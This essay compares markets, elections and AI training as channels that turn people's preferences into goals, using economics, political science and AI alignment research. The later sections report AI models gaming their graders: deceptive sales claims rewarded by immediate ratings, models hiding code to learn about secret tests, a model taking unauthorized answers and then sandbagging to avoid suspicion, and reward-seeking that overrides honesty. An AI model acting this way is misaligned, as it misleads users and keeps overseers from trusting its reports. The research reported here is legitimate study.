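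Exit takes little effort if there is another shop nearby, and it soon affects the baker's sales. But lower sales don't show whether customers left because of the crust, the price or a move to another town. A complaint can identify the crust as the problem, but it requires the customer to spend time on an awkward conversation. Any improvement also benefits everyone who buys rye, so each customer has a reason to leave the complaining to somebody else.

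Hirschman also argued that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the best at complaining and the first to leave. One of his main examples was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who most needed good service switched to trucks instead of pressing for improvements, and the government covered the railway's losses, so its managers had little reason to mind losing them. Loyalty can help by keeping people around long enough to complain.

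Exit also fails when every seller has the same fault. Suppose three bakeries all make soft crusts, and every month each one loses 100 disappointed customers to the other two and gains 100 from them. Their sales stay flat, so the bakers see no problem.

### Customers, citizens, raters and users

A citizen who wants to leave a badly run country may have to give up her job and friends, and another country has to let her in. Most people therefore rely on voice. Voting is an easy form of voice, but a ballot, like a purchase, doesn't include reasons. A letter or a speech at a public hearing conveys more but takes more effort.

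A paid rater who thinks a chatbot is getting worse can quit, but the company can't tell from this that she objects to the model. It may assume she wanted better pay or hours, and it can hire someone else. If she stays and both answers in a comparison are bad, picking the less bad one doesn't show that both were bad. She can report either problem only if the company gives her a comment box or lets her talk to its researchers.

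A user who cancels a subscription costs the company money, so his exit is harder to ignore. But it also removes his future ratings from the data. Suppose 1,000 users rate a chatbot's effusive style and 600 of them like it, an approval rate of 60 percent. If half of the 400 who dislike it leave, approval among the remaining 800 rises to 75 percent, although the chatbot hasn't changed. A developer who looks only at ratings would think the style had become more popular.

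### How long each signal takes

The table gives typical delays for the three channels.

| | Prices | Votes | Rater labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people send a signal | At every purchase | Every two to five years in most national elections | Many times an hour during a labeling project |
| How long before it changes the goal | Days for an order of flour, years for a new factory | Months or years, while legislatures pass laws | Often weeks or months, until the developer trains and releases a model |
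| Whether the change can be undone | A baker can bring back a loaf within days, but reopening a factory is hard | A new majority can repeal a law but can't undo a war | A developer can restore a saved model within days but can't undo advice that people have followed |

Edelman and colleagues argue that democratic feedback and regulation, which take years or decades, are too slow for technology that changes quickly. Training can respond much faster. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days of releasing it. But users could see that fault in the answers, while other faults appear only long after people have bought, voted or rated.

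### Goods whose quality shows late or never

A customer can judge a loaf of bread on the day she buys it, but judging a pension fund takes much longer. If a 25-year-old invests $10,000 and earns 5 percent a year, she will have about $70,000 at 65, compared with about $48,000 at 4 percent. By the time she learns which return her fund earned, she can't go back and choose another fund.

Some buyers never find out whether a purchase was worth the money. If a mechanic replaces a part that was working, the car runs just as well afterward, and the owner may recommend him to her friends. Economists call such purchases *credence goods*, because the buyer has to trust the seller even after the sale. Licensing and independent inspections can help, since they let someone with more knowledge check the work. A warranty helps when a fault appears later, because the seller has to pay to fix it.

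Even customers who notice a decline may stay because of *switching costs*, the time and money it takes to change suppliers. Suppose a rival app would be worth $2 a month more to a user, but moving her files would take $100 worth of her time. She would need 50 months to recover the cost, so her current supplier can let its service get slightly worse without losing her. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites research showing that these costs varied substantially among online stockbrokers. It also cites an argument that customers who can't take their data with them have less bargaining power when a platform changes its prices or service.

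### Rewarding relief but not preparedness

Voters can have trouble judging a policy whose benefit is less damage from a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in about 3,100 American counties in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separates spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control.

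A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next election cycle by about $49 million. That is a saving of about $7 for each dollar spent, or $15 when Healy and Malhotra include later years. These are averages for the projects the government chose, and an additional project might save less, but even one that saved a fifth as much would be worth its cost.

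Voters rewarded relief spending, but preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

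Delay doesn't fully explain this pattern. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the projects started and finished within one presidential term, so doubt about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main reason. Voters also rewarded only relief paid to individuals, and not relief that helped whole communities, such as debris removal.

Voters may also want preparedness without knowing who provides it. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults and found that 69 percent would give priority to prevention and 20 percent to relief. A survey answer commits respondents to nothing, but the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. They suggest that people hear about relief because it follows a disaster that is already in the news, while prevention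 gets little publicity. If so, voters have the right preference but lack the information to act on it when they choose a president.

### Do voters punish bad luck?

*Retrospective voting* means judging a government by its record. It works badly if voters can't tell poor decisions from bad luck. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that they often can't, and their best-known example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916. Three quarters of the rooms at shore resorts were empty in high season. *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (Achen and Bartels, 2018) restates their finding that President Woodrow Wilson then lost about 3 percentage points of the vote in the four beach counties, compared with the rest of the state.

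*Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (Fowler and Hall, 2017) examined all 97 recorded fatal attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect on presidential votes. It also repeated the New Jersey comparison in nearly 600 cases without an attack. Coastal and inland counties showed a statistically significant difference in 27 percent of those cases, while a reliable test should find one in about 5 percent.

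Achen and Bartels reply that they never claimed sharks generally affect elections, and that the 1916 attacks were unusual because they ruined a season's business and people blamed Wilson for failing to act. They also point to their evidence that voters usually punished the president's party for droughts and wet spells during the twentieth century. Fowler and Hall's comparisons are a serious problem for the New Jersey finding, since ordinary differences between the coast and the rest of the state could have produced it. Those comparisons don't address the evidence on droughts.

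Researchers have had a similar dispute about whether college football results affect elections. In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, researchers who had retested the claim agree that the evidence is weaker than earlier work suggested, but say their critics overstate how weak it is.

A real effect wouldn't prove that voters are irrational, either. Ashworth and colleagues argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that a disaster can give voters information about the people in office. Suppose 60 percent of sitting mayors and 50 percent of challengers are competent. Competent mayors maintain levees that hold in 90 percent of floods, while other mayors' levees hold in 50 percent.

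Voters learn nothing new and keep the mayor if there is no flood. The levee fails in 26 percent of floods. Voters who see it fail should put the chance that their mayor is competent at only 23 percent and elect the challenger. Some mayors would therefore lose their jobs because of floods, even if nobody blamed them for the rain.

Other evidence suggests that voters do pay attention to officials' actions. Gasper and Reeves, in *Make It Rain?*, studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006. Officials lost votes after severe weather damage, but their response to it had a far larger effect. When a president refused a governor's request for aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Natural Disasters, ‘Partisan Retrospection,’ and U.S. Presidential Elections*, report that voters' reactions also depend on whether the official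 belongs to their own party.

### Rating an answer before its results

A rater who judges an answer right away has to guess how following it would turn out, and the answer itself can influence that guess. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in a store has it. An honest chatbot tells her so and she leaves without one, while a dishonest chatbot says the cheapest model is 8K and she buys it. If she rates the conversation before she plugs in the television, the false answer will probably score higher, so training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for what it promises rather than for how the purchase turns out.

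In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They trained small chatbots to advise shoppers, with another AI model playing the customer and judging pairs of conversations. Some chatbots learned from judgments made right after the conversation, and others from judgments made after the judge had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought was really 8K. A chatbot's claims could still affect what the customer bought, but not how the purchase turned out.

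The researchers also scored how well each simulated shopper did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have been enough scored 0.8. In one experiment with immediate feedback, shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while their average score fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose.

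Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of one chatbot or the other.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average shopping score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss a serious fault, but the task suited the method because the researchers told each participant which feature to look for, the purchases weren't real, and a simulator could check the outcome almost instantly.

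Simulating what happens to a tenant who ends her lease early would require knowledge of local law and of her landlord. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's errors give the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because the chatbot's claims can't influence those errors. But a simulator that got the law wrong could still train the chatbot to give bad advice.

Developers could instead wait and ask people how things turned out. But OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, was in ChatGPT for only 641 days, by Wu's count. A rating arriving two years after a conversation would have been too late to correct GPT-4o, although it could have helped train a successor.

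### The removal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. The older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025).

Some users chose exit. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that several people commenting online said they had canceled in protest. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user announced "I'm done" and explained that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Announcing an exit in public is also a form of voice, because the post gave OpenAI the user's reason, while a silent cancellation would have shown only that it had lost a subscriber.

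*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 #Keep4o posts from August 6 to 14. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Lai uses Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice to explain why people protest when leaving is hard. Somebody who has spent a year learning how one model responds can't take that experience to a competitor. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about users in general.

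OpenAI reversed its decision within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI (2026) says the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with changes such as controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

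A second protest failed. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users about two weeks' notice. The company said the improvements users had asked for were in place and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, who had not regained access to the model, the share among paying users was higher. Fortune (2026) reports that a podcast received thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live interview with Altman. OpenAI still retired the model on schedule.

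Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3 percent were mainly about alternatives. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28 percent said that nothing else was equivalent. Complaints threaten a company less when the people making them see no alternative. But users who had quietly switched to another chatbot had little reason to post under that hashtag, so Wu's data can't show how many left.

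The protests are also ambiguous evidence about users' interests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment itself a safety concern. Some users had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others may have become dependent on a chatbot in a way they would regret. OpenAI could learn from the posts that people would miss GPT-4o, but it needed other evidence to judge whether they were better off with it.

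### Which errors each channel catches

Market feedback exposes stale bread within a day and an unreliable car within a few years. It exposes a poor pension fund too late to help the saver who bought it, though her experience may warn others. It may never expose a needless repair or a fault that every seller shares.

Elections correct most errors late, because voters usually have to wait for the next one to act on even an obvious failure, unless a protest or a court forces a change sooner. They can punish officials for a slow flood response within a few years. They may not learn about a neglected levee until it breaks, and by then the officials responsible may have left office. They may never notice that officials skipped a precaution if it turns out not to be needed, and people not yet born can't vote against the problems they will inherit.

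Users can rate an answer as rude or confusing within seconds. They can identify bad advice in a rating only if somebody asks them again after they have acted on it and they can trace the result to the advice. Immediate ratings can make such errors more common. Suppose a shopper gives a chatbot a high rating after it tells her that a television is 8K. If she later discovers that it isn't, she may avoid the store, but her rating still trains the chatbot to make the same false claim to other people. Developers therefore have good reason to use quick ratings for qualities that users can judge at once, such as clarity, and to check advice against what happened to the people who followed it.

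## How closely the resulting goals follow the signal

A signal about what people want can take effect through *adjustment* or *selection*. In adjustment, an existing firm, politician or AI model changes in a way that raises its score. For example, if a town's purchases show that people want more rye bread, a baker may read his sales figures and make more rye. If he ignores the figures and goes bankrupt, a rival who always preferred baking rye may take over his customers. This is selection, in which low scorers drop out and high scorers stay, even if none of them has changed.

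Both routes exist in all three channels.

| | Selection | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Unprofitable firms close and profitable ones expand | Managers change products, prices and staff to earn more |
| Politicians | Voters replace officials | Officials change their positions to keep their seats |
| AI models | Developers release some versions and retire others | Training changes a model's weights |

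Selection works only on what is already available. If every baker in town refuses to bake rye, bankruptcies alone won't produce any.

### How firms survive without aiming at profit

In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian showed how much selection could explain even if people never adjusted their behavior. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had gas stations. Before long, everyone still driving would be on that road. Similarly, firms that lose money eventually run out of it, whether or not their managers understand why. Economists can therefore expect surviving firms to do mostly profitable things, even if the managers guess, follow habits or copy each other.

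In Alchian's account, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, which is much easier to achieve than the highest possible profit. A bakery that earns $3,000 a month can stay open for decades even if a better oven schedule would earn it $5,000.

Many badly run firms survive. Chad Syverson found in 2004 that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. In a 2013 study, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management advice to a randomly chosen group of Indian textile plants, whose productivity rose 17 percent within a year. Many owners hadn't known about the recommended practices or had doubted they would be profitable. Better-run rivals hadn't driven these firms out, partly because even good firms grew slowly. Their owners trusted few people outside their families to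 manage a new plant.

Managers may also want things other than profit. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied American firms after some states made hostile takeovers harder, which made managers less likely to be replaced by a new owner. Wages rose, firms closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. The managers seem to have used their greater job security to avoid difficult decisions.

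### Higher profit and worse-off customers

Owners try to close this gap by paying executives partly in stock options. But O'Reilly (2023) points out in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* that this gives the people who are supposed to restrain a company the same goal as the company. Pursuing profit more closely helps customers only if profit depends on serving them well.

O'Reilly's examples include Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid painkiller OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the warnings to doctors. Annual sales of the drug rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. A patient who kept refilling a prescription brought in the same revenue whether she was still in pain or had become addicted.

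In 2022, Abby Alpert and colleagues found strong evidence that OxyContin's marketing did lasting harm. Five states had required doctors to write opioid prescriptions on special three-part forms, and Purdue appears to have marketed the drug less there. Pharmacies and hospitals in those states received less than half as much OxyContin per person as those in other states. The five states had higher overdose death rates than the others before 1996, but deaths then grew much more slowly there for two decades.

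The case shows that managers who cared less about profit would have done less damage, but not that profit usually works against customers. Patients couldn't judge the risk for themselves, and addiction created its own demand, neither of which is true of rye bread. O'Reilly recommends treating profit as a requirement, like fuel on a car trip, while pursuing other goals. This is compatible with Alchian's argument, because a firm that only has to make some profit can afford to turn down a harmful sale. Strong competition makes firms less able to do so. Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, argues that competitive pressure favors whatever pursues a measurable stand-in for its goal most efficiently, and that this reduces the variety needed for long-term adaptation.

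### Do voters change politicians or only choose them?

A politician who wants to win may adjust her positions toward what voters want. Alternatively, each candidate may do what she believes in once elected, so voters influence policy only by choosing between candidates. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, set out to separate these possibilities, which is difficult because liberal districts would have liberal representatives in either case.

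They used elections to the US House of Representatives between 1946 and 1995 that a Democrat barely won or barely lost. A district where the Democrat got 50.5 percent is, on average, much like one where the Democrat got 49.5 percent, so which party holds the seat is close to random. But the winning party has an advantage next time, because sitting members usually get reelected. Democrats were 48 percentage points more likely to win the next election in districts they had barely won than in districts they had barely lost.

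If voters change politicians' positions, this advantage should affect both parties. A Democrat with a safer seat could vote in a more liberal way, and a Republican would have to move left to compete. The researchers measured positions with a liberal group's ratings of members' votes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Right after the close elections, the Democratic winners scored 47.6 points higher than the Republican winners. If no one changed position afterward, the gap between the two sets of districts in the next term should be

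$$0.48 \times 47.6 \approx 22.8$$

The actual gap was 21.2 points. Changes in politicians' positions therefore contributed about −1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Button repeated the analysis with newer statistical methods in *A Replication of 'Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?'* and reached the same conclusion.

The result is convincing on whether members respond to how secure their party is in a district, but it doesn't show whether they respond to who lives there. *How Do Voters Matter?* studies the second question using changes in district boundaries in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Adding Democratic voters to a district made its representative vote further to the left, partly because a Democrat was more likely to hold the seat and partly because individual representatives changed how they voted. A politician may ignore a change in her party's odds and still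 notice that she has new constituents. Both parties could also move together as national opinion changes, and a comparison of districts within the same election would miss this.

Elections seem to have a clearer effect on conduct that nearly all voters dislike. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in audits of Brazilian towns that mayors who could run again misused 27 percent less public money than mayors in their last permitted term. An official can become more honest without giving up her political beliefs, so reelection may control corruption better than it changes ideology.

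### What training leaves open

Training adjusts an AI model much more directly. The learning algorithm changes the model's weights after each batch of scored answers, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the model to detect that its approval is falling.

The scores cover only what the model does during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game to reach a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward couldn't distinguish between them.

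Researchers still lack a principled way to predict which of several such goals an agent will learn. To study this, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 environments outside their training.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* emphasizes another limit, which is that a scoring system can evaluate only behavior that the model tries. If a chatbot never admits during training that it doesn't know something, even a perfect reward for such honesty will have nothing to reinforce.

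### Too much of a good score

Even on the cases it covers, a reward model copies raters' judgments imperfectly, and heavy optimization can exploit its mistakes. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this *over-optimization* in 2022. They used one large reward model in place of human raters so that they could always check the "true" score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

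One of their methods was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one the copy scored highest. The gain in true score closely followed the formula

$$d\,(a-bd), \quad\text{where}\quad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The number $a$ reflects how useful the copy is at first, and $b$ how quickly its errors reduce that usefulness. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, keeping the best of 6 answers adds 0.74 to the true score, and keeping the best of 150 adds 1. Keeping the best of 22,000 adds only 0.75, because a search that large finds answers the copy badly overrates.

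Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model gave no benefit beyond that of stopping earlier. Outside such an experiment, a developer can't look up the true score, so they have to collect new human judgments to find out when it has started to fall. Halpern and colleagues add that even when a reward model combines raters' preferences in a desirable way, the AI model trained with it may not.

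*Reward hacking* is a more blatant form of the problem: a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model hid code in its early submissions to learn about secret tests. Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

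People do the same when their pay depends on a flawed measure. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo raised the number the bank was counting by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, possibly as many as 3.5 million.

### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

A developer can also get unwanted behavior when the scoring is correct. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how, using an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and $\omega$ the factor by which one step of training changes that answer's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is then

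$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. The full equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970, has another term for cases where the trait itself changes. That term is zero for traits that can be determined from the answer itself.

Suppose 1 percent of a model's attempts at a task include reasoning about how the answer will be checked. Those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. Training rewards only success, not the reasoning itself. If each training step scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the share with this reasoning grows from 1 percent to 1.2 percent after one step, 49 percent after 25 steps and 99 percent after 50.

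Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests, even though the reward signal was accurate because arithmetic has right answers. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change.

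This also makes adjustment harder to distinguish from selection. Training adjusts one model by making some of its possible answers more common and others less common, much as a market does with firms. Traits that merely accompany success can therefore spread too, just as green awnings might become more common among bakeries if the best bakers happened to like green.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is to work out what the scoring process rewards and do that.

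An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, explains the reasoning with a simplified model. An AI trained on a single task can learn a habit that works without thinking about rewards, so thinking about them no longer gives it an advantage. With hundreds of different tasks, it needs hundreds of habits, while skill at guessing what earns a reward may carry over between tasks. If the training is varied enough, even a very rare tendency to think about rewards can become dominant.

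The conclusion depends on that skill giving an advantage to begin with and carrying over at least as well as ordinary skills. The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic. One reader objected that task-specific habits may be easier to learn, and another that thinking about rewards has a downside, which the simplified model omits.

### Models that side with the grader

In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al.), a direct test of *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its *grader* rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. Whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one whose goal is to do what the developer intends. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what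 models believed about the grader.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader supposedly liked, the model was siding with the grader. The documents had to describe users' preferences as well, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it. The method also correctly identified whom a model was trying to please when the researchers had deliberately trained it to please a known party.

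They applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the model's choices in coding tasks increasingly favored the grader. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

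| | Documents saying the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents saying the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often when it believed the grader wanted the task finished as it had before it saw any documents. When it believed the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise almost every time. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

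These results concern automated graders of coding work, so they don't show that a chatbot trained on human ratings would behave the same way. The public version of o3 also had safety training that these checkpoints lacked. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The study was a short-course project covering one family of models, but it is a good reason not to treat reward-seeking as an inevitable result of training.

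A reward-seeking model doesn't follow the signal reliably, because it has to guess what the signal is. OpenAI describes how a model meant to refuse dangerous instructions may recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that it rewards obedience.

### Is training more precise than selection?

One could argue that training carries preferences into goals more precisely than markets or elections do. The argument needs several premises:

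- The score reflects what people want.
- Training can change a model's behavior, while selection has to wait for a suitable firm or politician to appear.
- Each answer gets its own score, while a firm's profit sums up thousands of decisions.
- What a model learns from scored answers carries over correctly to other situations.
- The model adopts the aim behind the score instead of aiming at the score.

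Assuming the score is right, the premises about changing behavior answer by answer have the best support. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Voters could not change a sitting senator's behavior that much in a few weeks. Firms differ less from models in this respect, because a baker also sees sales figures for each kind of loaf and can adjust each price.

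The evidence on how training carries over is mixed. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that rewarding a set of beneficial traits also improved its models' behavior more broadly. But in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Both results show that narrow training can have wide effects, which makes it powerful but not obviously precise.

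*The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) shows that populations of organisms can gain information about a changing environment more efficiently than comparable learning processes do. But bacteria pass on their traits almost exactly, whereas a successful bakery can't easily reproduce what makes it good. AI models can be copied perfectly, so they may be better suited to selection than firms are. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that many copies offer no protection when they all face the same conditions and make the same mistake.

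The premise about the model's aim is the weakest. More training examples won't necessarily help, because a reward-seeking model that guesses correctly gets full reward on them too. Selection may have an advantage here. In the study of close elections, representatives kept voting the same way when their party's prospects in the district changed, so a voter who chose a representative for her voting record could expect that record to continue. The match to the voter's preferences is only rough, but it doesn't depend on the representative believing that anyone is evaluating her votes.

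Training is therefore the more precise way to shape behavior that a developer can score, but nobody has shown that it also shapes a model's goals more precisely. The obvious check is to see what a model does when pleasing the grader conflicts with serving users. Højmark and colleagues openly described such a conflict to GPT-5.5. The model treated the choice as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. Both a model loyal to users and one trying to pass the test would do this.

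## Arguments for relying on one channel

Some economists want markets to settle most questions, and some political theorists want elections to have the last word, but neither group wants its preferred channel to decide everything. Their dispute is mostly about *second-order* rather than *first-order* tasks, a distinction that Pennington (2017), in *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets*, borrows from the political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson. Deciding how much rye bread to bake is a first-order task, while deciding whether bakers, voters or officials should make that choice, and changing the arrangement if it works badly, is a second-order task.

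### Prices

The best-known argument for markets runs as follows:

1. In a competitive market, nobody could gain without someone else losing.
2. Real markets are close enough to competitive ones.
3. If the result is unfair, a government can move money between people and leave the rest to prices.
4. So prices should decide what the economy produces.

The claim about competitive markets is the *first welfare theorem*. Quint (2014) proves it in *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs* for an economy in which people buy the best basket of goods they can afford, firms maximize profit, and supply equals demand. Suppose a different arrangement would make Nora better off and nobody worse off. Her new basket must cost more than she can spend, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one. The new baskets together are therefore worth more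 at current prices than the old ones. Producing them from the same resources would earn some firm a higher profit, but every firm already earns the most it can, so the arrangement is impossible.

The theorem has several conditions:

- No buyer or seller is big enough to affect prices.
- Each person could always benefit from a little more of something.
- One person's consumption or production doesn't directly help or harm anyone else.
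- Everything people care about has a market, with prices that everyone knows.

*First Welfare Theorem* (2018), a set of lecture notes by Quint, gives an example of how the theorem can fail without the condition about wanting more. Suppose Max has two loaves and doesn't care what he eats, while Bea has two cheeses and likes both foods. They swap a loaf for a cheese at equal prices, and supply equals demand. But Max could give Bea everything he has, which would make her better off and him no worse off. Quint adds that the theorem doesn't show that markets will reach an equilibrium, or even that one exists.

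Real markets often fail to meet these conditions. Greenwald and Stiglitz show in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that when people lack information or some markets are missing, a tax or subsidy could almost always help someone without harming anyone. Pennington replies that no government knows enough to find the right one, and quotes Stiglitz's admission that a full correction would require far more information than anyone has.

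Pennington therefore defends markets without relying on the theorem. Thousands of people act on what they know locally and learn of their mistakes through profits and losses. If one baker misjudges demand, his own business suffers, while a regulator's mistake affects the whole market. This is a better argument for markets than the theorem because the comparison is with real governments instead of an ideal. It works best when losses fall on whoever made the mistake, but the smoke from a bakery harms its neighbors.

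The claim about redistribution relies on the *second welfare theorem*. Under further assumptions about tastes and technology, a market can reach any efficient result if a government first moves the right amounts of money between people. But someone has to choose those amounts, and they can't use prices to do it, because prices depend on who has the money.

### An economy run on prices alone

McAllester applies the case for prices to an economy in which AI does all the work, including management, and proposes that such an economy should maximize what people consume, with each good weighted by its market price. A theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich implies that a central planner and profit-seeking AI agents would then judge production plans the same way.

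Suppose an acre of land can produce 100 rye loaves that sell for $6 or 120 white loaves that sell for $5. Either use yields $600. Consumers in this economy don't buy land, so it has no market price, but a planner can give it a *shadow price* of $600 an acre. Both breads then break even. If no unused process would make a profit either, the plan passes Kantorovich's test, which means no small change would improve it. If white bread rises to $5.50, an acre of it yields $660. The planner would move land to white bread to raise the total value of output, and an agent renting land at $600 an acre would do the same for the $60 profit on each acre.

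The test treats prices as fixed, but an AI system that accounted for its own effect on prices might behave very differently. For example, if 100 units of water sell for $1 each and 50 units would sell for $3 each, halving the supply raises total spending from $100 to $150. McAllester warns that such an economy could have "alignment vulnerabilities" and wants its controls to keep favoring changes that raise consumption at current prices.

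McAllester sets fairness aside, apart from the earlier point about an equal basic income. In an economy without wages, most people would have little to spend besides that income. Whoever set it would largely decide how much each person's wants counted, so even an economy run on prices would need another way to set it.

### Votes

The case for giving elections the last word combines several ideas:

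1. Everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, and adults are usually the best judges of their own.
2. People have to share some things, such as clean air, whatever each of them buys.
3. A society needs a way to choose between markets, agencies and votes, and to reconsider when a choice fails. Elections do this best.
4. Elected governments can rewrite the rules of markets and of AI training.
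5. So elections should have the last word.

The political scientist Robert Dahl developed the argument from equal standing in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). One objection is that people with more at stake may deserve more than an equal vote. But somebody would have to measure the stakes, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

Another objection is that many voters know little about what they are deciding. Knight and Johnson (2013), in *Defending The Priority of Democracy*, cite a result by Christian List and Robert Goodin that a large electorate can still choose well. Suppose each of 1,000 voters has a 40 percent chance of picking the best of three options and a 30 percent chance of picking each of the others. The best option then wins more than 99.9 percent of the time. This assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, which they don't if they all trust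 the same misleading source. Knight and Johnson put little weight on the result because they doubt that every political problem has a correct solution.

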